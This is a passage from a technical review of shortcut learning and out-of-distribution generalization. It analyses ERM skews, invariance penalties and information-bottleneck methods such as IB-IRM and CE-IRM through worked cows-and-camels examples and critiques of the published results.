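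The theory applies most directly to a third test, because the classifier there is linear. The task was to predict obesity from data on people's habits and body measurements. Nagarajan and colleagues selected 581 people whose use of public transport matched the label and 10 whose use did not, and trained a maximum-margin classifier on them. It was 99.5% accurate on test cases where transport matched the label and 57.2% accurate where it did not. When trained on the full data, where transport and obesity were nearly unrelated, the classifier got every test case right.

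### Statistical skew: an early push that fades slowly

Even when the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, training may stop long before reaching it. If both weights start at zero in the example with four kinds of picture, every picture has the same loss, so the first gradient step averages the features times the labels. This step adds 1 to the shape weight and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the background weight, or 0.8 when p = 0.9.

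For the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss here, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the rest of the training exactly. After time t,

w_inv + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_inv − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

With p = 0.9, the weights develop as follows.

| Training time t | Shape weight | Background weight | Background ÷ shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
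| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The background weight rises to ½·ln(p/(1 − p)) and never falls. Its share shrinks only because the shape weight keeps growing like ln t, and reducing the ratio of background to shape from 0.13 to 0.08 takes a hundred times as much training. Theorem 2 extends this result to any of the easy tasks without a geometric skew. The ratio of the background's contribution to the shape's falls in proportion to 1/ln t, with an upper bound proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), so the ratio falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

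In this example the shape weight is always larger, so the classifier never misclassifies a cow on ordinary sand. At t = 10,000 the background signal would have to be about eight times as strong as in training to change an answer. The skew does more damage when the shape signal is weak. If the shape values are a hundred times smaller than the background values, as in the cows-and-camels test of Aubin and colleagues, the first step changes the score several thousand times as much through the background as through the shape. This helps explain why their trained models learned little beyond the background.

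A classifier trained on ordinary data may be affected by both skews, so Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the statistical one in an experiment. They made a version of each image for every possible value of the spurious feature, so the feature was unrelated to the label. Then they duplicated the images whose feature value matched their label until these outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin classifier, so the larger dataset has a statistical skew but no geometric one. On both digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on it lost more accuracy when the spurious feature changed than networks trained without the duplicates. On CIFAR-10, even the network trained without duplicates was somewhat sensitive to the feature, which neither skew explains.

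### How far this carries over to invariance penalties

All these results concern ERM, and Nagarajan and colleagues prove nothing about training with an invariance penalty. Part of the argument still applies with such a penalty, as the start and end of training show.

If all predictions start at zero, the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties have no effect on the first training step. The derivative in IRMv1's penalty is zero in every environment, so the gradient of its square is zero too. The risks are equal in all environments, so V-REx's variance and its gradient are also zero. For any λ, the first step is therefore the same as ERM's, and it changes the background weight in proportion to 2p − 1.

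After that, V-REx can help. Suppose the background matches the animal 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other. For the four kinds of picture, the two countries' risks then differ whenever the background has any weight, so the penalty pulls that weight towards zero, even though the exact invariance condition allows a nonzero weight. But the pull weakens quickly, because along ERM's path the risks shrink like 1/t and their variance shrinks like 1/t², so the variance soon matters little next to the loss. If the match rate is the same in both countries, the penalty doesn't pull the weight towards zero.

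By the end of training, a classifier that fits every picture confidently has almost no loss in any environment, so both penalties are close to zero whether it uses shape alone or the mixture with weights 1.98 and 0.98. The mixture still reaches a given margin with a far smaller norm, so the geometric skew should affect penalized training too, unless the penalty is strong enough to prevent such a confident fit. How strongly the skew affects penalized training is an open question, because the convergence result behind the theorem covers only the plain loss. A different penalty, on the variance of the features, can speed up the decline of the background's share, as the next section explains.

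### Wrong labels make the background cheaper

Label errors also push training toward the background. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) studies linear classifiers with a few shape and background features and thousands of irrelevant ones. The irrelevant features let the classifier memorize any picture that its main rule gets wrong, but each memorized picture increases the weight norm.

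If the background matches the true animal in 900 of 1,000 pictures and all labels are correct, a classifier based on shape has nothing to memorize, while one based on the background must memorize the other 100 pictures. If a quarter of the labels are instead wrong at random, the shape classifier must memorize 250 pictures. The background classifier must memorize 300, made up of 225 with wrong labels among the matching pictures and 75 with correct labels among the rest. The advantage of shape falls from 100 pictures to 50.

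In general the advantage is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) pictures, where n is the number of pictures, γ the share with a matching background and η the share of wrong labels. Theorem 4.2 compares this with the cost of the main rules themselves. With high probability, the background classifier has the smaller total norm if

‖shape weights‖² − ‖background weights‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)·C,

where C is the average cost of memorizing one picture. Label noise and a stronger correlation make this easier to satisfy, and more data makes it harder. The theorem compares only two extreme classifiers, but in a simulation with 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, the classifier that could use all features also moved towards the background as the noise increased. Without noise, ERM had been almost perfect on the minority.

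Such random mistakes leave the shape fully informative, so the invariance condition still permits mixtures. Qiao and Low argue that the practical penalties nevertheless help because they discourage memorization. For a single picture, they write IRMv1's gradient as ERM's gradient times a factor that can be negative. At λ = 100, the factor is negative for scores between about 0.01 and 1.3, or probabilities between just over 50% and about 78% for the recorded label. In that range, training lowers the model's confidence in the label. The argument is suggestive but incomplete, because IRMv1 squares the average derivative over a whole environment, where one memorized picture has little effect and errors can cancel.

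Qiao and Low's experiments on coloured MNIST support their argument. ERM kept up with IRM and V-REx when there was little label noise, but fell well behind as the noise increased, and it memorized more of the wrong labels. IRM and V-REx did not keep this advantage on photographs. One test used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land, divided into two environments. Wrong labels in 10% of the training data lowered accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 82% to 65% for ERM, from 79% to 63% for IRM and from 78% to 67% for V-REx. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need too little further training to memorize much. The two environments also differed by less than two percentage points in how often the background matched the bird, which left little variation for the IRM and V-REx penalties to act on.

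### When training switches to the background

Training can give the background some weight without letting it decide the answer. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) identifies when the background goes from having some weight to deciding the answer. The model is a linear classifier with one shape bit and one background bit, trained on unlimited data with a ridge penalty (weight decay), which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the logistic loss. If the shape predicts the label perfectly, the background weight is positive but always smaller than the shape weight, so the classifier makes no errors on either background. For example, with p = 0.9 and a ridge term of 0.005 times the squared norm, the shape weight is 2.98 and the background weight is 0.85. Nagarajan and colleagues propose such a penalty because it speeds up convergence,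 but Li's result shows that at a fixed strength it still leaves the background some weight.

If the shape is imperfect and its errors are independent of the background's, the classifier switches entirely to the background once the background is more reliable on average. This is why ERM's predictions followed the background in the first comparison with IRM, where the shape was right only 75% of the time. The switch can do harm in a new country, but if the background still matches the animal more than 75% of the time there, following it gives fewer errors than following that shape.

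In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that a network trained on coloured MNIST learned the colour quickly and the digit only later, as the early push towards easy features would suggest. Random noise in the images increased the network's reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. Smaller training batches reduced that reliance.

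Li and colleagues explain the effect of batch size by modelling training as a game in which each example strengthens one of two subnetworks, one for the shortcut and one for the correct feature. More examples come to strengthen whichever subnetwork reduces their loss faster. In this model, training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the correct feature. But the model assumes that the two subnetworks exist and share no neurons, so the experiment is better evidence for the batch-size effect than the model is.

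### Where in the network it happens

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, asked which layers make a network rely on a shortcut. They trained pairs of networks in parallel, one on clean data and one on data with a shortcut, and exchanged blocks of layers between them during training to measure how much of the extra error came from each part. They tested four architectures and three kinds of shortcut, including backgrounds that almost always matched the bird in the picture.

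Several blocks contributed to the shortcut. The earlier and middle blocks mostly introduced the spurious feature, at a depth that depended on the dataset and the architecture. The networks lost useful features mainly at the end. In pretrained networks with the strongest correlations, the final linear layer accounted for 67% to 88% of that loss.

In a ResNet trained on the bird pictures, the shortcut raised the error on clean test pictures from 2.1% to 18.2%. Training only the final layer on clean data removed about two thirds of that increase, so the earlier layers still supplied much of the information about the bird. Training every layer except the final one on clean data removed almost all of the increase, even though the final layer still learned from pictures with the shortcut.

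## Filtering out the background by compression

When shape determines the label, the invariance condition permits every classifier that labels the training pictures correctly, including those that also use the background. Another criterion is needed to select among them, and *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes choosing the least complex. A representation of both shape and background contains more information about the picture than shape alone, but the extra information doesn't improve the prediction, so a penalty on information should remove it.

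### Entropy and the information bottleneck

The usual measure of information is entropy. If Z takes the value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z)·ln p(z),

which is 0 for a constant and ln k for k equally likely values. The unit is the nat, so a fair coin has ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The conditional entropy H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. The mutual information I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Z.

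The information bottleneck is a rule for choosing a representation Z of a picture X with label Y:

minimize I(X; Z) − θ·I(Y; Z).

The first term penalizes all information about the picture, the second rewards information about the label, and θ sets the balance. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) describes the solutions as generalized minimal sufficient statistics, summaries that keep everything relevant to the label and as little else as possible. If a network computes Z from X without randomness, H(Z | X) is zero and I(X; Z) equals H(Z), so compressing the picture means lowering the entropy of the representation.

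In the earlier example with one bit for shape and one for background, the background matches the animal with probability p. Each bit alone has entropy ln 2. Their joint entropy is ln 2 + H(p), where H(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p).

| Representation | Entropy, p = 0.9 | Errors, p = 0.9 | Entropy, p = 1 | Errors, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.693 | 0% | 0.693 | 0% |
| Background | 0.693 | 10% | 0.693 | 0% |
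| Both | 1.018 | 0% | 0.693 | 0% |

At p = 0.9, shape has the lowest entropy of the representations that make no errors. At p = 0.99 its advantage is small, because adding the background to shape raises the entropy by only 0.056 nats. At p = 1 the three rows are identical, so compression gives no reason to choose shape.

The calculation depends on where in the model one measures the entropy. A linear classifier with weights 1 on shape and 0.8 on background has four possible scores, 1.8, 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and their entropy is 1.018. Its final answers, "cow" and "camel", have entropy 0.693, the same as for a classifier that uses shape alone. A deep network can round the four scores to two values inside an early layer. A penalty on a later layer then has the same value whether or not the network used the background. The theory below avoids this problem by assuming linear models.

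### IB-IRM and its guarantee

Compression alone is not enough to exclude the background when shape is an imperfect predictor. If a blurry shape is right 75% of the time and the background 80% or 90%, the background is more accurate. Both are single bits with the same entropy, so compression favors neither. In this case, the invariance condition excludes the background.

Some problems need both invariance and compression. Suppose annotators make random mistakes, the background depends on the animal, and a caption matches the recorded label more reliably in some countries than in others. The caption helps to detect the mistakes, but by a different amount in each country, so it fails the invariance test. The background gives no information about the mistakes and passes the test together with shape, but it adds entropy, so compression removes it.

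*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* therefore combines the two in a method called IB-IRM:

minimize Σₑ hₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: the average risk is at most r, and w minimizes Rₑ(v∘Φ) over all classifiers v, for every training environment e.

Here hₑ is the entropy of the model's score in environment e. The limit r on the risk is needed to rule out a constant score, which has the lowest entropy. Dropping the invariance constraint gives IB-ERM.

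The first half of the paper's Theorem 4 covers fully informative features. It keeps the earlier assumptions that training shapes are bounded and strictly separable and that new environments contain no new shapes, but it allows new backgrounds. It also assumes that the background measurements in training are a linear function of the shape measurements plus independent, zero-mean noise W. If r equals the rate of label noise, every solution of IB-ERM and IB-IRM has the lowest possible error in every environment, but some solutions of ERM and IRM do not.

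The proof moves the weight on the background over to the shape. Suppose the background measurement is the shape measurement plus W, where W is +0.5 or −0.5. A classifier with weights 1 and 0.8 has the score

shape + 0.8 × (shape + W) = 1.8 × shape + 0.8 × W.

If this score has the correct sign for both values of W, then so does 1.8 × shape, which is the average of the two scores. The sum of two independent, non-constant quantities has more entropy than either one, so dropping the W term lowers the entropy without adding errors. The minimum therefore has no weight on the background. The argument would not apply if the background determined the animal exactly, as in the example with p = 1, because W would then be constant.

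The value of r matters a great deal. With correct labels and p = 0.9, allowing 10% errors instead of 0% would also let the learner use the background alone. The background would compress as well as a one-bit shape and better than any shape score with more than two equally likely values. In practice, nobody knows the rate of label noise exactly.

The argument works for discrete measurements, but the version for continuous ones has a gap. Differential entropy, the entropy of a continuous quantity, replaces the sum with an integral over the density. It depends on scale: a uniform quantity of width L has entropy ln L, so shrinking all scores lowers it without limit. To prevent this, the paper adds a little noise to the score and requires the weights to have some minimum length. But subtracting the background from the shape also shrinks the scores, even when the weights meet that minimum. Suppose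 cows have shapes between 0.9 and 1.1, camels have shapes between −1.1 and −0.9, W is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and the weights must have length at least 1. Using shape alone, with weight 1, gives an entropy of −0.92. Weights of 0.76 on shape and −0.66 on the background also make no errors, and their entropy is below −1.19. The proof relies on replacing this classifier with 0.10 × shape, but that weight is too short to be allowed. So the theorem does not hold in this case unless the added noise is large enough to hide the difference.

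The second half of Theorem 4 concerns linear regression with partially informative features. With more than 2d environments in general position, where d is the number of input dimensions, IRM and IB-IRM succeed, but ERM and IB-ERM fail. Compression contributes nothing to this result, because only two predictors are invariant, the ideal one and the one that always outputs zero, and the limit on the risk excludes the second. Still, IB-IRM is the only one of the four methods with a guarantee in both halves of the theorem.

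### Variance in place of entropy

Entropy is hard to minimize by gradient descent, so the practical version instead adds γ times the variance of the model's output to IRMv1's loss in each environment.

The justification is that a Gaussian has the highest differential entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so reducing the variance reduces an upper bound on the entropy. The bound is loosest when scores cluster tightly around two values, as the ideal classifier's scores do in the two-bit example.

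In that example the variance penalty nevertheless works very well, for a reason that has little to do with entropy. Code both bits as ±1, and let x = w_inv + w_spu be the margin on pictures with a matching background and y = w_inv − w_spu the margin on the others. With the exponential loss and no IRMv1 penalty, the objective becomes

p·(e^(−x) + γx²) + (1 − p)·(e^(−y) + γy²).

Both brackets have their minimum at the same margin, so x = y at the optimum and the background weight is zero. For γ = 0.58 the common margin is 0.515.

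Theorem 5 in the paper compares how fast IB-ERM and ERM reduce the ratio of background weight to shape weight under continuous gradient descent. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.58, the bound guarantees that IB-ERM's ratio falls to 0.001 by about time 2,600, in the units of the previous section, when ERM's ratio is still at least 0.09. The exact solution in that section puts ERM's ratio at 0.15 at that time. Solving the equations for IB-ERM shows that its ratio reaches 0.001 much earlier, at about time 17, when ERM's ratio is 0.40. IB-ERM's ratio falls faster because the penalty gives both margins a finite target, which they approach exponentially.

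A common target for all margins is a disadvantage when shapes vary. In the earlier squared-loss example, the shape measurement was 1 or 3 for cows and −1 or −3 for camels, and the background matched the animal 90% of the time. No weight on shape alone gives all these animals the same margin, so the background helps even the margins out. With γ = 0.58, minimizing the penalized loss gives shape a weight of 0.156 and the background 0.164, so the classifier mistakes a cow with shape 1 on sand for a camel. The penalty is meant to remove reliance on the background but causes it in this example, because without the penalty gradient descent would eventually approach the maximum-margin classifier, which gives the background no weight here.

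In a deep network, the penalty can be applied at different layers. The theory concerns the output, but in the paper's experiments on coloured digits the penalty worked much better on the layer before it. The network can cut the variance in that layer to a quarter without changing any prediction, by halving all the layer's features and doubling the weights of the final layer. So lower variance there is weak evidence that the network has discarded any information.

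### Minimizing entropy within each class

Nguyen and colleagues penalize H(Z | Y), the entropy of the features among pictures with the same label. This is the θ = 1 case of the deterministic information bottleneck, which minimizes H(Z) − θ·I(Y; Z), since H(Z) − I(Y; Z) = H(Z | Y).

Their analysis starts from a single learned feature

Z = a·Z_inv + b·Z_sp,

where Z_inv is a true invariant feature, such as a measurement of the shape, and Z_sp is a spurious invariant feature, such as a measurement of the background. They assume that Z_inv and Z_sp are independent given the label, and that Z, Z_inv and Z_sp all have variance 1 within each class. Together these conditions imply a² + b² = 1. A further assumption is that H(Z_inv | Y) < H(Z_sp | Y), so that animals with the same label resemble one another more than their backgrounds do. Finally, they assume that a method such as IRM, when it minimizes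 its loss subject to H(Z | Y) ≤ γ, always returns a mixture of this form.

Lemma 1 states that H(Z | Y) is at least H(Z_inv | Y), with equality only if b = 0. The proof uses a standard inequality for independent quantities with a² + b² = 1, which for each label y gives

H(a·Z_inv + b·Z_sp | Y = y) ≥ a²·H(Z_inv | Y = y) + b²·H(Z_sp | Y = y).

Averaging over the labels and replacing a² with 1 − b² leads to

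H(Z | Y) ≥ H(Z_inv | Y) + b²·[H(Z_sp | Y) − H(Z_inv | Y)].

The bracket is positive by assumption, so any weight on the background raises the entropy above its minimum.

Theorem 1 follows from setting γ equal to H(Z_inv | Y), because the constraint and the lemma then leave only b = 0. But choosing this γ requires knowing the entropy of the feature that the method is supposed to find. If γ is smaller, no mixture satisfies the constraint, which contradicts the assumption that IRM returns one for every γ. Some background can remain if γ is larger. For example, suppose the shape is uniform within each class, with entropy 1.242, and the background is Gaussian, with entropy 1.419. If γ is too large by 0.05, the lemma's bound allows b² to be as large as 0.28.

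The practical method, CE-IRM, adds the conditional entropy to IRMv1's loss with a weight β. Since H(Y) is fixed by the data, this is equivalent to minimizing

IRMv1 loss + β·H(Z) + β·H(Y | Z).

Nguyen and colleagues adapt the code of IB-IRM, which penalizes variance, for the first two terms. For the last term, they use a variational bound, which is the loss of a classifier that predicts the label from Z.

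This substitution does not fit the theorem. If the variance within each class is fixed at 1, the total variance of Z can change only through the distance between the class averages. Suppose the averages for cows and camels are +2 and −2 on the shape feature, and +1 and −1 on the background feature. With equal numbers of each animal, the total variance is 5 for shape and 2 for background. On its own, the variance penalty would favour the background because the background separates the animals less well. In real training the variance within classes is not fixed, so the penalty can also shrink it, but this is no longer the theorem's setting.

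### When the background is the simpler feature

Nguyen and colleagues' result depends on the shape having lower entropy than the background within each class. If the background has the lower entropy instead, the same lemma with the two swapped shows that the minimum is at a = 0, where only the background remains. The method therefore keeps whichever feature has the lower entropy given the class.

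For features with only two values, the more reliable feature always has the lower conditional entropy. If shape matches the label 75% of the time, its conditional entropy is 0.562, and if the background matches 90% of the time, its conditional entropy is 0.325. The assumption therefore requires shape to be more reliable than the background, which excludes the cases in which a learner is most likely to rely on the shortcut. A background that always matches the animal has conditional entropy 0, the lowest possible for a discrete feature.

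If the shape is Gaussian within each class, the assumption can never hold for continuous features at unit variance, because a Gaussian has the maximum entropy at that variance, 1.419, and no background can exceed it. If the background is also Gaussian, every mixture with a² + b² = 1 is Gaussian with variance 1, so the criterion has the same value for all of them. This covers the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which both kinds of feature are Gaussian in each environment. Pooling the environments makes the problem worse, because the cows' backgrounds then cluster around a different mean for each country. Their pooled distribution is not Gaussian, so at unit variance the background has less entropy than the shape.

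Photographs could also easily reverse the order. If cows come in ten equally common shapes and stand on plain grass or plain sand, the shape has an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30 nats within the class, and the background has at most ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A non-linear network might merge the ten shapes into one value, "cow", and so reduce their entropy to zero. Whether it does depends on training, so one cannot check the assumption by looking at the animals.

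*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives examples in which the same weakness causes IB-IRM to fail. In one, the shape takes six equally common values, −4, −3 and −2 for camels and 2, 3 and 4 for cows. The background always matches the animal in training, with values of ±1 in one country and ±0.5 in the other. A score based on shape has entropy ln 6 = 1.79, and one based on the background has 0.693. Both scores are invariant and classify every training picture correctly, so IB-IRM selects the one with lower entropy, which is the background. In a third country, where the backgrounds are swapped, it misclassifies every animal.

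In the other example, one country has only camels and the other only cows. The background is constant within each country, so its entropy there is zero, while the animal's shape still varies. IB-IRM again selects the background, which predicts the animal here because it identifies the country. In a new country where cows and camels share one background, half of IB-IRM's predictions are wrong.

Deng and Jia generalize these examples in a theorem stating that IB-IRM fails whenever the training backgrounds of cows and camels are linearly separable and have less entropy than the shapes in every environment. The theorem is too broad as stated, because it compares the entropy of all the background measurements with that of all the shape measurements, while IB-IRM can use a single combination of measurements. Suppose the label depends only on neck length, which is +1 or −1, and the shape also includes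 coat pattern, which has many values. If the background measurement is neck length plus noise of ±0.1, it is separable and has less entropy than neck length and coat pattern together. But neck length alone has less entropy than the background, so IB-IRM uses neck length and succeeds, in agreement with Theorem 4.

The examples are valid, and Deng and Jia argue that separable backgrounds are common when pictures have many dimensions. If each country contributes one typical background for cows and one for camels, a linear rule can probably separate the cow backgrounds from the camel backgrounds, as long as the number of countries is less than half the number of background dimensions. Backgrounds that vary within a country are harder to separate.

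In Deng and Jia's experiments with linear models, compression sometimes made test error much worse. In one synthetic problem, the spurious features had lower entropy but the invariant ones had a much larger margin. With three training environments, ERM's average test error was 18%, while IB-ERM's and IB-IRM's were both 50%. IB-ERM did better than ERM in a version of the cows-and-camels test where the background always matched the animal in training, with 22% error against 45%. Deng and Jia attribute this to the lower entropy of the animal features, but those features have lower entropy only because their values are a hundred times smaller. A classifier that relied equally on the animal and the background would get about a quarter of the pictures wrong when the backgrounds were shuffled, so the 22% may reflect a mixture of the two instead of greater reliance on the animal. Their remedy, discussed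 in the next section, obtains labels for a pair of counterfactual examples to test whether the learned features are spurious. If they are, it removes them from the data and trains again.

### Results of IB-ERM, IB-IRM and CE-IRM

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* compares the methods on several datasets from earlier sections. The table gives average test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs. The "Gaussian test" is another of Aubin and colleagues' linear tests and follows the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

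| Dataset | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class coloured MNIST | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 61.5 ± 1.5 | 71.8 ± 0.7 | 71.8 ± 0.7 |
| Cows and camels, 3 environments | 58 ± 1 | 55 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Cows and camels, 6 environments | 63 ± 6 | 54 ± 1 | 98 ± 5 | 57 ± 11 |
| Gaussian test, 3 environments | 52 ± 7 | 52 ± 7 | 51 ± 6 | 52 ± 7 |
| Gaussian test, 6 environments | 67 ± 18 | 86 ± 18 | 74 ± 20 | 81 ± 19 |
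| Camera traps | 49.8 ± 4.4 | 54.6 ± 1.3 | 56.4 ± 2.1 | 54.1 ± 2.0 |
| COCO | 22.7 ± 1.0 | 18.5 ± 10.2 | 31.7 ± 2.4 | 25.1 ± 1.0 |

The clearest success is on the cows-and-camels test, which the researchers repeated with 50 random datasets. IB-ERM solved it almost perfectly with both three and six environments. IB-IRM solved it with three but did little better than guessing with six, although more environments should not hurt. The search tried 20 random settings, which may have been too few to find good strengths for both of IB-IRM's penalties.

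On ten-class coloured MNIST, with five runs per method, compression raised accuracy by about 11 points. IB-ERM and IB-IRM had the same accuracy, so the invariance penalty added no measurable benefit. Accuracy stayed far below the oracle's 99%. Compression plausibly helped by removing the background faster during training, as in Theorem 5. Theorem 4 doesn't explain the gain, because ideal ERM solutions would already succeed on this dataset.

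On the Gaussian test, which has partially informative features, IRM did better than IB-ERM once there were six environments. With three, every method was close to guessing. The test has five background features, so at least six environments are necessary according to Rosenfeld and colleagues' count.

The evidence from photographs is more limited. The camera-trap result comes from one test location and three runs, and IB-ERM's lead over IRM is smaller than the standard deviation of IB-ERM's results. In the COCO experiment, the test backgrounds have colours that never occur in training, which is the situation Theorem 4 addresses. IB-ERM scored nine points higher than ERM in four runs without any tuning, but it still misclassified more than two thirds of the pictures. Adding the invariance penalty lowered the average in both experiments.

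Nguyen and colleagues report 85.7 ± 0.9 for CE-IRM on ten-class coloured MNIST, 14 points more than IB-IRM. They took the other methods' results from the earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods, and they used a different network. Its convolutional layers have 256, 128 and 64 feature maps, while the earlier network's have 64, 128 and 256. The penalized layer is therefore narrower, which could itself compress the representation. CE-IRM's loss also differs from IB-IRM's by a term that is a classification loss, similar to the one both methods already minimize. Without a run of IB-IRM in the same network, the 14-point difference is not good evidence for conditional entropy.

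The dataset satisfies one of their assumptions, since colour and handwriting are independent given the digit. It is less clear that it satisfies the assumption about entropy. In the pooled training data, the colour has only 0.28 nats of entropy given the digit, while people write the same digit in many ways. The network would have to remove most of this variation in handwriting before the digit became the simpler feature.

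On the Gaussian test with six environments, CE-IRM reached 84 ± 19 and IRM reached 86 ± 18. When a random rotation mixed the features, CE-IRM reached 90 ± 17 and IRM again reached 86 ± 18. CE-IRM's averages come from five runs, so their standard error is about eight points and neither difference means much. An advantage for CE-IRM would have been surprising, because the shape features are Gaussian and the entropy assumption fails.

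### Compression with a noisy encoder

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, write both principles in terms of mutual information. With D for the environment a picture comes from, their objective is

maximize I(Z; Y) − λ·I(Y; D | Z) − β·I(X; Z).

The middle term measures how much knowing the country would help predict the label once the features are known. It is zero when the label's relation to the features is the same in every country. Comparing the losses of two classifiers trained on the same features, one of which also receives the country, gives an estimate of the term. This works with non-linear classifiers, unlike IRMv1's derivative with respect to a single multiplier.

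The last term uses an encoder that adds Gaussian noise to its features, and it penalizes the divergence between the distribution of each picture's noisy features and a fixed reference distribution. The network can't reduce this penalty without consequence just by making its features smaller. If only the averages shrink, the noise obscures them, and if the noise shrinks too, the divergence grows.

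Their argument that compression selects the right feature is less convincing. They consider a linear classifier that may use only one feature and must satisfy IRM's constraint, and they state that a spurious invariant feature cannot give the lowest training risk. The earlier example with two countries contradicts this. A stable combination of greenness and greyness was right 76% of the time and the shape was right 75% of the time, so a classifier restricted to one feature would choose the background.

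On ten-class coloured MNIST, Li and colleagues report a test accuracy of 74.2 ± 4.8%, compared with 71.8 ± 0.7% for IB-IRM. The difference is smaller than the spread of their result. They report 11.2% for ERM, about chance for ten digits, although ERM reached 60.3% in the earlier experiments on what they describe as the same dataset. Their IB-IRM figure matches the earlier one to two decimal places, so the comparison may mix results from different set-ups.

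They also tested their method on CIFAR-10 images with coloured lines that were correlated with the class in training and absent in the test. It reached an accuracy of 71.0 ± 0.4, compared with 69.7 ± 0.4 for IB-ERM, 65.6 ± 0.3 for ERM and 42.7 ± 0.3 for IRM. They then removed each of the two penalties in turn to measure its contribution. The resulting test accuracies, 69.52 ± 0.80 and 66.93 ± 0.33, are identical for the coloured digits and the CIFAR-10 images. Results on such different datasets are unlikely to match to two decimals, so at least one pair of numbers is probably a copying error, and it is unclear how much compression contributed.

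Across seven standard datasets, most of them photographs, their method averaged 64.9%, compared with 63.2% for ERM and 64.0% for the best of the other methods. Its success depended on a very weak bottleneck. In a test on rotated digits, with a linear classifier and the other settings fixed, accuracy was 95.1% at β = 0.0001 but 61.1% at β = 0.001. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) describes the general trade-off between a tight bottleneck, which keeps the dominant features but discards subtle ones that may be needed in new environments, and a loose one, which lets irrelevant information through. For cows and camels, the grass may well be the dominant feature and the animal's shape the subtle one.

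## Other ways to separate the animal from its background

An entropy penalty keeps the wrong feature when the background is simpler than the animal. Other remedies rely on information that neither IRM nor compression uses, such as the spread of features within each class, edited pictures, or unlabelled pictures from the new country.

### Matching distributions in rounds

IRM compares countries only through the expected label. Feature matching compares the distribution of the features within each class, P(Φ(X) | Y), so it can reject background combinations that IRM accepts. Take the two countries where cows have average greenness and greyness of (1, 0) and (0, 1), with variance 1 for both properties. Suppose that greenness and greyness now have a correlation of 0.5 within each class in the second country. The projection t has a larger variance there, so IRM rejects it, but IRM can instead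 use

u = 0.318 × greenness + 0.466 × greyness.

Among cows, the mean and the variance of u are both 0.318 in the first country and both 0.466 in the second. The best coefficient on u depends only on the ratio of mean to variance, which is 1 in both countries, so u passes IRM's test. Feature matching rejects u because its mean and variance differ between the countries.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, prove that this idea can work with far fewer environments than IRM needs. They keep the Gaussian features and linear mixing of Rosenfeld and colleagues but change the background's covariance. In the original model all background properties have the same variance σ_e² and no correlations. In the new one the covariance in environment e is

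Σ_e = Σ̄_e + G_e G_eᵀ,

where Σ̄_e can be any covariance matrix up to a certain size, and G_e is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers, different for each environment. The random part makes it very unlikely that several countries agree in many background directions at once. IRM and ERM can still fail in this model with up to d_e environments.

The algorithm divides the countries into small groups and uses one group per round. In each round it looks for the largest set of directions in which, within each class, the features' average squares and products match across that round's countries. It keeps only those directions. It stops when the number of remaining dimensions equals the number of invariant features, which must be specified in advance, and then trains a classifier by ERM.

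Roughly counting equations shows why the rounds help. Suppose there are 1,000 background dimensions. A choice of 500 directions among them has 500 × 500 = 250,000 free parameters, and each country after the first adds 500 × 501/2 = 125,250 equations. Three countries give 250,500 equations, which is more than the number of parameters, so a round with a few countries removes at least half of the background. Ten such rounds remove nearly all of it. Excluding every background direction in one step would take about 1,000 countries, because a single direction has 999 free parameters and each country after the first adds only one equation. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of rounds grows only like log d_e, and that each round needs a constant number of environments up to logarithmic factors.

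The guarantee depends as much on the random covariances as on the rounds. Chen and colleagues mention a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments in the same model, though they call it extremely brittle. The distribution of shapes within each class must also be the same in every environment. Feature matching would therefore reject the shape in the earlier example, where the share of cows with a cow-like shape rose from 75% to 92%.

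In experiments on Gaussian data with 3 invariant and 32 background features, the algorithm was the most accurate method for a given number of environments. They did not apply it directly to neural networks, because its matching stage does not account for whether the features help predict the label. Instead, they added a matching penalty to ordinary training on images of digits. Each image had an extra row of noisy pixels whose covariance depended on the environment. Matching at several layers worked better than matching only at the last one, but the advantage depended on making the layers progressively narrower.

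### Finding the background in class averages

In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) solve the original model of Rosenfeld and colleagues without IRM's difficult optimization. In that model the average cow picture in country e is Aμ_c + Bμ_e, where the matrices A and B mix shape and background into the picture. The shape term Aμ_c is the same in every country, so subtracting one country's average cow picture from another's leaves only background. Their method, ISR-Mean, collects these differences, removes the directions they span and trains a linear classifier on what remains.

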